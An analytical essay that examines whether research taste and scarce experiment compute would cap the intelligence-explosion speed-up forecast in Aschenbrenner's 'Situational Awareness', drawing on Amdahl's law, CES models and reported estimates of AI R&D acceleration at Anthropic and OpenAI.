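# Research taste as a limit on Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion

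## What did Aschenbrenner claim, and how much of it rests on research taste?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor stronger than itself. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, put numbers and dates on the idea in a 165-page monograph, "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired him after roughly a year, as Goldman (2026) recounts in Fortune. He later founded a hedge fund based on the monograph's forecasts.

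Aschenbrenner makes the argument in "From AGI to Superintelligence", the second chapter of his monograph *Situational Awareness*. He starts from AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can match human experts at cognitive work. Such AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher. He argues that a lab could run so many of these automated researchers that a decade of progress in AI methods would take a year or less. Superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, would follow.

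Many critics accept that AI will write the code but doubt that coding was ever what held research back. They think progress depends on having the computing power to run experiments and on research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. The strength of this objection to Aschenbrenner depends on how much of his own case already relies on taste, and quite a lot of it does.

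Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach a given ability with less training compute, the computing power used to train it. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from these methods, so a lab that doubles its chips and also finds a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so five OOMs are a factor of 100,000.

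### From half an OOM a year to five

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress adds about 0.5 OOMs a year, which means that each year a given result takes roughly a third of the compute it took the year before. Ten years at that rate would add five OOMs. He estimates that effective compute grew by that much between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that he likens to a preschooler and a smart high schooler.

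Later data support the trend fairly well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss (its average error in predicting text) fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.85 OOMs over seven years, or 0.4 a year. Because the difference compounds, 0.5 a year would have given a factor of about 3,200, and over a decade the slower rate gives four OOMs instead of five. The paper also collects estimates from other researchers, which mostly run from 3x to 10x a year, depending on how much of the training process they cover. One group finds only 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x at the frontier. Half an OOM a year (about 3.2x) is within the range of these estimates, and little of the dispute depends on the exact figure.

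Aschenbrenner then estimates the AI workforce from the number of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and he expects fleets of tens of millions of them by 2027. He assumes each GPU costs about $1 an hour and tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $0.03 per thousand, GPT-4 Turbo's price at the time. The fleet would then produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He roughly guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would match nearly 200 million people thinking around the clock. Setting aside half the GPUs for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million.

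In this calculation, Aschenbrenner assumes that much stronger models will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. He also treats a token from a model as worth as much as a token of a good researcher's thought, which is a bigger assumption than it looks. He says the exact numbers don't matter much. That seems right about the size of the workforce, because even a tenth of his estimate would far exceed the few hundred researchers at a leading lab.

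These researchers would soon run faster than people, too. Under a formula from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, a lab can trade k³ parallel copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times faster. If k is 5 and the copies start at about five times human speed, 100 million researchers become about one million at roughly 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to find further speed-ups of 10x or 100x, since a few hundred people found a tenfold speed-up in the year after GPT-4. These gains would soon let all 100 million run at 100 times human speed.

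Research effort thus rises about a million-fold. Aschenbrenner claims only that this would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, raising it from 0.5 to five orders of magnitude a year.

Aschenbrenner grants that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but he answers with another rough calculation. Half an OOM a year makes a hundredfold gain in four years, while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort produced a hundred times the progress, automated researchers who get better with every gain should be able to keep the process going. This calculation counts researchers but leaves out the chips they had for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat such chips as part of research effort, and cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is more than a hundredfold in four years. If much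 of the progress came from having more chips, the labs' record is weak evidence about what extra researchers could do without more chips.

### The concession about compute

Experiment compute is the computing power available for testing research ideas, as distinct from the compute that runs the automated researchers. Aschenbrenner calls it probably the most important bottleneck. He treats research effort and experiment compute as complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If they were substitutes, a big enough workforce could make up for any shortage of chips. He writes that the millions of new researchers would have no more experiment compute than their human predecessors and might sit waiting for their experiments to finish.

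The arithmetic shows how much he concedes. Suppose the pace of progress grows as a power of research effort:

pace = effort^λ, so 10 = (10⁶)^λ, and λ = 1/6.

On that curve, a lab that doubled its workforce would speed up by about 12%. If one also counts each researcher's hundredfold speed, effort rises more than ten-million-fold and the exponent drops below one seventh. Aschenbrenner never states an exponent, and he thinks a tenfold pace is if anything conservative. Still, a critic who says that a vast amount of extra research labour would produce little progress is not really contradicting him, because he has already discounted the labour by a factor of 100,000.

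The power law is also slightly misleading, because Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup comes from getting more out of each unit of experiment compute, not from headcount. With that compute held fixed, progress can speed up only if each unit yields more. He finds it "hard to believe" that 100 million first-rate researchers couldn't raise the yield at least tenfold, and he takes a tenfold yield to mean a tenfold pace. The huge workforce matters because it can put an enormous amount of thought into each experiment.

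### Getting ten times more from the same chips

Some of his reasons have little to do with taste. As the automated researchers find methods that need less compute, the same chips can run more experiments. Better ways of spreading a training job over many sites might also let a lab train on the chips that normally serve its users, and he guesses that this alone would give a 10x gain. But someone has to discover these methods first, using the experiment compute already available.

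Aschenbrenner's argument about small-scale testing rests partly on research taste. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model and extrapolate with scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed eight GPUs for a few days. Aschenbrenner expects clusters to grow so much that a lab could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's level in a year as experiments. Human researchers could do that with the same cluster, so the growth in hardware adds nothing to the tenfold speedup. Automated researchers might add something if, as he suggests, they skipped compute-intensive checks on marginal gains and pursued only the big wins. To do that, they would need to know which wins will be big and which small results will hold up at full size. Small tests can mislead if methods improve at different rates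 for small and large models.

Aschenbrenner also argues that automated researchers would waste less compute on mistakes. He imagines a thousand of them spending the equivalent of a month on the code before an experiment starts. He asked some colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that most projects could save 3x to 10x on compute by avoiding silly bugs, getting things right on the first try and running only experiments with a high value of information (roughly, those whose results would change what the researcher does next). This informal poll is the closest he comes to a measurement. The estimate combines debugging, which is a coding skill, with picking informative experiments, which is taste. His case hardly needs taste if debugging accounts for most of a 10x saving, but if debugging accounts for only 2x, most of the rest has to come from taste.

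His remaining reason is intuition, which he illustrates with a story. An intern at a frontier lab kept suggesting experiments, and the senior researcher supervising the intern kept saying there was no need to run them because the results were predictable. Years of trying things on models had taught the supervisor what would work. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could develop much better intuition by reading the whole machine-learning literature, learning from every experiment at the lab and training to predict the outcomes of millions more. It might learn to tell from the first 1% of a large training run whether the run will succeed.

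Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark for research taste, explain that prediction is valuable because a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't have to run the experiment, and can save the compute for experiments whose outcome is uncertain. To get a tenfold saving from this alone, a lab would have to skip nine in ten of the experiments it now runs without losing anything. The intern's story doesn't show that anyone can do that, because if the intern dropped the experiments, nobody found out whether the supervisor was right.

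Aschenbrenner also cites the AI researcher Jason Wei on "yolo runs", Wei's name for getting the dozens of settings and details of an experiment right on the first try, by intuition. Wei says that "the people who can do this are surely 10-100x AI researchers." Aschenbrenner likewise says that some researchers get ten times as much done as others with the same compute. Tenfold differences may well exist among people, but the leading labs already employ many of the best, and today's pace of 0.5 OOMs a year includes their contribution. To multiply that pace by ten, automated researchers would have to beat the labs' best judgement, or at least apply judgement of that quality to every experiment, instead of only the ones that a few busy people have time for.

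In a later essay, *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei used yolo runs as an example of something another researcher might do better. Wei concluded that imitating such people would never be enough to surpass them, because they relied on strengths Wei lacked. The essay compares this with language models, which learn to solve maths problems better from their own attempts than from human-written solutions. If taste is similar, reading every paper won't be enough to give a model superhuman taste, and the model will need feedback from real experiments. A lab's old records can supply some of that feedback. Getting the rest would use experiment compute, which is in short supply.

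### Which parts of taste the argument needs

Jaffe and Sherburn also define a compute multiplier, which is the experiment compute a reference expert needs to reach a result divided by the compute a given researcher needs to reach the same result. A researcher who needs half as much compute as the expert has a multiplier of two. In these terms, Aschenbrenner forecasts that automated researchers will have a multiplier of at least ten relative to the people now at the labs. Clean code and methods that need less compute would supply part of that gain, but much of the rest has to come from knowing which experiments to run and predicting their results, so the tenfold figure is partly a claim about research taste.

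Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as skill in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Picking problems is part of direction-setting, which means choosing what to work on and which lines of research to continue or drop. Design and interpretation make up experimental taste, which matters once the problem is given. For example, a lab sets direction when it chooses between working on better training data and a new model design. It designs experiments when it works out which two or three runs would show whether the new design helps, and it interprets results when it decides whether a 1% improvement is real or noise.

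Aschenbrenner argues at length that AI would be superhuman at designing experiments, and nearly everything he writes about prediction, settings and informative experiments is about design. For interpreting results, he suggests judging large runs from small or early ones, but he says little about how to tell a real gain from one due to chance.

Aschenbrenner mostly assumes that AI will be able to set research directions. He describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with new questions or ideas, testing them, interpreting the results and repeating, and he expects from simple extrapolation that AI will be able to do all of it by the end of 2027. His main support is that some of the biggest breakthroughs were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. But many ideas that failed were also simple, and researchers had to choose which ones to pursue.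 He also assumes taste when he asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's most important advances, and explicitly not 100 million junior engineers. Yet he treats direction as decisive when his friend James Bradbury asks why academics contribute so little to frontier progress. Part of his answer is that academics work on the wrong things.

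### The slower timetable

The fast version of the forecast has AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In Situational Awareness Aschenbrenner allows for a slower one, because the last tenth of a researcher's job may be especially hard to automate and people would remain a bottleneck until AI can do it. His best guess is that this costs a couple of years:

- In 2026/27, AI is almost an automated engineer but has blind spots elsewhere. Work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster, and progress begins to pick up.
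- In 2027/28, AI can do more than 90% of a researcher's job, and progress runs at 3 times the old pace or more.
- In 2028/29, progress reaches 10 times the old pace or more and leads to superintelligence.

So far events are keeping up with this schedule. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3x to 3x). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI improving AI.

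Aschenbrenner's current figures are close to that. In a letter to his investors of 24 November 2026, he put algorithmic progress at 2 to 3 times its former pace and overall AI progress at 1.5 to 2 times, and predicted about three years' worth of progress in 2027, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Chinese report for Tencent. He also told them to expect full superintelligence in 2028, the date in his fast version, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He has a good deal of money invested on the basis of such forecasts, and the letter disclosed that his fund had lost 65% in the third quarter.

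The slower timetable predicts a roughly doubled pace for a period when AI does most of the engineering and people still supply much of the taste.

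## Does direction-setting cap the speed-up once coding is cheap?

Critics think people could keep supplying research taste for much longer than the couple of years Aschenbrenner allows. If AI can't set research directions well, faster coding only lets the lab finish each piece of work sooner and then wait for a person to choose the next one.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) that direction-setting would limit the speed-up. Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) develop into research agents and make AI progress up to 100 times faster. Lambert argues that this could happen only if inefficient use of compute and the difficulty of implementing ideas were the only limits on research. In practice,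 researchers explore the data, build intuitions and start big runs on a hunch. AI systems are heading towards fast trial and error on narrow signals such as benchmark scores. Lambert thinks this improves models slightly but would never lead anyone to try training GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until it produced OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Lambert also gives a smaller example from work on a model called Tülu 3. The team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following data also improved the model's maths and reasoning. Lambert counts this as luck, because the team would not have found it by following a score.

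In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a similar "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But choosing a direction is about as open-ended as research gets. A lab may need months to find out whether a line of work was worth starting, and it rarely learns what the alternatives would have yielded.

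AI has improved very quickly at tasks with verifiable results. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test involves no direction-setting.

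### What Amdahl's law allows

The objection holds up even under generous assumptions about coding. Suppose AI did everything except direction-setting, perfectly and almost instantly. Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for a job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s).

The term 1−p is the share of the work that still goes at human pace. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1−p). If direction-setting is 10% of the work and stays at human pace, the limit is 10x. If it is 20%, the limit is 5x.

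| Share of work left at human pace | Rest goes 10x faster | Rest goes 100x faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

Aschenbrenner forecasts a tenfold speed-up, which direction-setting would rule out only if it takes more than 10% of the work. Anthropic puts the share under 10%. At 5%, a lab would reach a tenfold speed-up once everything else went 19 times faster, even if people still made every choice of direction.

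But Amdahl's law counts only time, and a poor choice of direction also wastes experiments. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a month, and 20 of them belong to productive lines of work. If worse choices cut the 20 to 10, the lab would get half as much from the same chips, however quickly its agents wrote the code. The formula would miss this loss because the work took no longer. Better choices could likewise double the lab's output without saving any time. Direction-setting multiplies the value of all the work that follows it, so the share of time it takes is a poor measure of its importance.

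The people who choose what to work on would also come under more strain, because running at ten times the old pace would require them to make ten times as many choices just as well. Anthropic already reports something similar. Its staff, working with Claude, come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck.

### Low apples and high apples

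Under Amdahl's law a lab at least keeps whatever speed-up it gets. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, allow for something worse, a burst of progress that fades. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot picks faster or more cheaply but reaches only those up to a height λ. The share still on the tree is

remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

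Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. AI effort appears only in the first term, which covers the low apples. If λ is 0.6, agents working alone can never get the remainder below 40%, however much the lab spends on them.

A new model therefore brings a quick gain, and then the lab goes back to relying on people. They find the same fraction of the remaining possible improvements per dollar as they did before the agents arrived. The paper's loose estimate is that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent again wouldn't add as much again, because the easy gains would be gone.

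Some of their evidence comes from a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and AI labs have since adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by merging two chip operations. These examples date from early 2026, and newer models can presumably do better.

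In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer concludes from the model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. That goes further than the model does, because λ only marks where agents stop, not why. For the initial training of large models, Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents stop because it is slow and expensive to test whether a change works at scale. That limit has as much to do with chips as with taste. They also concede that the model leaves out how each human discovery creates new low apples for the agents.

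### Forty-five times the code, twice the pace

In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's October securities filing, which Infobae covered in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September". Anthropic's research has sped up far less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

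That estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

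The gap between the 45-fold increase in code and METR's twofold figure doesn't show how much taste limits research, because the two figures measure different things. Code is an input to research, while METR measured its output. The code figure compares a single quarter with 2024, while METR's compares a year of progress with roughly the year and a half before it. Anthropic's models also improve because the company trains them with more compute, which faster coding doesn't supply. Anthropic also reported only an eightfold increase in code for the second quarter. A jump from 8 to 45 in three months suggests that the company counted differently, or that engineers now produce a lot of code that has little value to research.

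Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what the eightfold figure meant for research. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model where output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa's central guess is lower, at 2.5x, because AI writes wordier code and people now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

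Putting 45 into the same formula gives a gain in labour of about 6.7 times. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so Kwa uses a formula from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt in which progress grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 6.7 times the labour speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.8 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress must go roughly 2.5 to 3 times faster for overall capabilities to advance twice as fast, because the rest of the advance comes from growth in training compute. These models would therefore predict that 45 times the code roughly doubles the overall pace.

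The match is partly luck. Kwa's estimate barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work when code increases eightfold, but it depends on this a lot when code increases 45-fold. If the two are fairly strong complements, the estimate for the 45-fold increase drops from 6.7 to about 3.7. Still, the calculation shows why the labs' totals can't settle the dispute. Progress in it is limited by both the half of the job that isn't coding and the supply of chips for experiments, so a lab with superb taste and too few chips could report the same two figures as a lab with plenty of chips and slow, mediocre choices. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below half, while METR guesses that share is about 80%.

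The eightfold figure is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Amdahl's law. If every result needed the same amount of code as before, and the non-coding half of the job went no faster, a lab could use only twice as much code. Kwa infers that extra code can replace some of the other work, as when a researcher builds a quick test instead of thinking a question through. A sceptic could reply that most of the extra code does little for research, and could also cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

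If direction-setting caps the speed-up, Anthropic may not have reached that cap yet. Cotra estimates that researchers' labour must speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace and sustain it as ideas get harder to find. Under Amdahl's law, that would mean at most a tenth of the original work is still done at human pace. The tenfold estimate is very rough, and it would be lower if extra chips contributed more to the speed-up. But there is now an obvious acceleration, contrary to Lambert's 2025 prediction. According to Lorica, METR found nothing obvious that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

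### What researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines which parts of their work the company's researchers delegate, sorting the output of its coding agents into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Very little of that output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

This is weaker evidence of poor taste than it may seem, because deciding takes few tokens. An instruction to drop a line of research fits in a sentence, while the code to pursue it might run to thousands of lines. A human research director's written output would be just as lopsided. The figure also reflects what researchers choose to delegate, and they may keep the planning because they enjoy it or because they are accountable for the results. A more important finding is that over half of the successful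 four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, though OpenAI doesn't separate corrections of judgement from help with a stuck tool.

By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. The objection assumes that AI has already made coding easy, but at OpenAI the agents did worst at a kind of coding.

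Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision and may not have chosen the projects it led. If people led the other 74%, the total was only about 1.35 times what they led, so a doubled pace would have to come largely from other sources, such as AI's help on human-led projects or more chips.

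### Would a hard last tenth matter for long?

Aschenbrenner accepts the economics behind the objection. In Situational Awareness, he writes that if AI automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. But he expects the hard last 10% to delay full automation by a couple of years at most, because one more generation of models, or the removal of some obvious limitation, should be enough to automate it. He adds that by the time AI matches people at its weakest skill, it will be far better than they are at coding.

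His interim forecast of a threefold speed-up is quite modest under Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the rest only has to go about four times faster.

His estimate of a couple of years is harder to defend. The labs' trends do support it. Claude's share of projects led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) reports that its agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March. But people had chosen to hand over those tasks, often with the goal already set. Aschenbrenner extrapolates from AI's general progress and gives no particular reason to expect direction-setting to improve at the same rate as coding. Models can practise coding on problems where a test immediately checks the answer. Iyer doubts that anyone can build an equivalent for choosing research problems,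 because that would mean letting a model rediscover a field from scratch. Two years might be enough, but progress in coding is weak evidence that it will be.

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research even if it never acquires good taste. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that. People can therefore focus on setting direction, which is a few percent of the work, and steer far more research than before. Anthropic says this still implies "compounding acceleration".

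Lambert partly agrees about the facts, writing in Interconnects that most of the compute at the top labs goes to fairly well-understood gains for the next model. If so, a lab could go much faster for years without a great idea. But incremental work also requires taste, because someone has to judge which small gains will survive at full scale. In an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same essay, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

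"Compounding" is too strong a word if taste stays fixed. With 5% of the work left at human pace, making everything else 100 times faster gives a speed-up of 16.8x, and making it 1,000 times faster gives 19.6x. Both are well above the tenfold pace that Aschenbrenner forecast, but each further improvement in the agents would add less. Acceleration could keep compounding only if the human share kept shrinking, or if better agents kept finding improvements that their predecessors had missed. Cunningham and Shetty give a condition for the second case. They measure an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete, in human working time, and each doubling of that length has to improve the agents' research enough to more than double it again in the next generation. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is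 funny, and cites Claude's improving choices of next step in research sessions as an early sign. If so, the human share will shrink, but the argument for continued compounding will then depend on models acquiring taste.

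## Can better taste make up for scarce experiment compute?

Even if models acquire excellent taste, they will still need chips to test their ideas. Aschenbrenner thinks James Bradbury has raised perhaps the most compelling form of the case against him. Bradbury asks why tens of thousands of machine learning academics contribute so little to progress at the frontier if more research effort would speed up AI so much. Perhaps a thousand people inside the labs do most of that work. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough compute.

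Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are good enough to count, and that until recently most of the field wasn't even working on large language models. Those who do don't know the many training details the labs have worked out, so they can't tell which problems matter. They may also compare a new method with a badly tuned older one, so nobody can tell whether the new method is better. As a counterexample, he mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, though it didn't seem to be finding better algorithms much faster.

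Much of this reply concerns taste in picking problems and designing fair comparisons. But the labs' researchers learned which details matter by running experiments on large models, which academics couldn't afford to do. Bradbury could therefore accept the point about know-how and still blame the shortage of chips. Academics lack both know-how and chips, so comparing them with the labs can't show which shortage matters more.

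Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, so that cognitive labour rose 900-fold while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting to run.

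The five researchers interviewed were split on how much improving experimental design would help. One thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might run more of the valuable ones. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

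### How far extra labour can go

Economists often describe a trade-off like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Tom Davidson applies one to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). The pace is therefore capped at 2x today's if ρ is −1 and 32x if ρ is −0.2. The cap is 10x, the speed-up Aschenbrenner forecasts, if ρ is about −0.3.

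| Increase in labour, compute fixed | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.6x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 6.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 1,000,000x | 2.0x | 9.6x | 24x | 1,000x |
| No limit | 2x | 10x | 32x | no cap |

The interviews do little to narrow this down. If 900 times the labour gives a 2x speed-up, ρ is −1 and the speed-up is capped at 2x. If it gives a 20x speed-up, ρ is about −0.07 and the cap is roughly 20,000x.

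Better taste, unlike a bigger workforce, raises the lab's compute multiplier, so the lab gets more out of each chip. In the formula, taste therefore multiplies both K and the cap by the same amount. If ρ is −1, a fivefold gain in taste lifts the cap from 2x to 10x, whereas adding researchers leaves it at 2x. The lab would still need the extra labour to get near the new cap. With the old workforce, the pace would rise only about 1.7x, because the lab would have too few people to carry out the work.

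Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as to time. If a lab used a fifth of its experiment compute for full-scale checks that researchers were unwilling to skip, even perfect foresight about everything else would raise the research yield per unit of compute at most fivefold.

### Two readings of the labs' past spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from labs' choices how well labour can replace compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can easily replace people with chips will shift heavily towards chips. The strength of that shift gives the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if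 it is above 1, in which case there is no cap on what extra labour can achieve.

Their first specification uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. The second uses the number of experiments a lab can run on models close in size to its largest, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more experiments.

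Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs spent a growing share of their research money on it, as one would expect if chips can replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Measured by the price of such experiments, compute was taking a growing share of spending even as it became more expensive, which suggests that the labs couldn't do without it. So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

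The data can't settle that, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

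In the second specification, taste affects a factor that Whitfill and Wu call x. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the largest models, x is 1,000, and the lab can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, in effect assuming that AI extrapolates no better than people do. Automated researchers with better experimental taste could raise x and ease the bottleneck, even if the pessimistic estimate is right.

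*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but small experiments may still reveal little about what works in ever larger models. For example, one of the Forethought interviewees said that training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the two earlier models might have dropped it.

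### Would compute bind only late?

Critics at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used an estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, about −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at about 6x. Davidson objects that such studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero. One explanation is that firms redesign production to suit plentiful inputs, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

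Davidson's other reasons depend more on the quality of research. The manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of having more capable ones. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster a lab would progress if everyone there were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Davidson also expects better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. And a lab needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as small-scale tests or better software around an existing model.

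Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute might not strongly limit progress until labour has grown by around five OOMs. Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance of gaining five OOMs of effective compute in under a year without extra hardware.

Compute would start to matter earlier than "late" suggests. At 1,000 times the labour, the speed-up is 10x if ρ is −0.2 and 32x if ρ is 0. That is a threefold gap two orders of magnitude before the point at which Davidson expects compute to bind. Davidson's range also depends on the judgement that a cap below 10x is implausible, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

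The claim that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments is also open to challenge. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve the largest training runs as much as they improve the tests. If tests have to keep pace with those runs, the lab can't run more tests than before. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank over the past decade, because training runs outgrew the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but the labs were also hiring quickly and buying more chips in those years, which may have hidden a weaker one.

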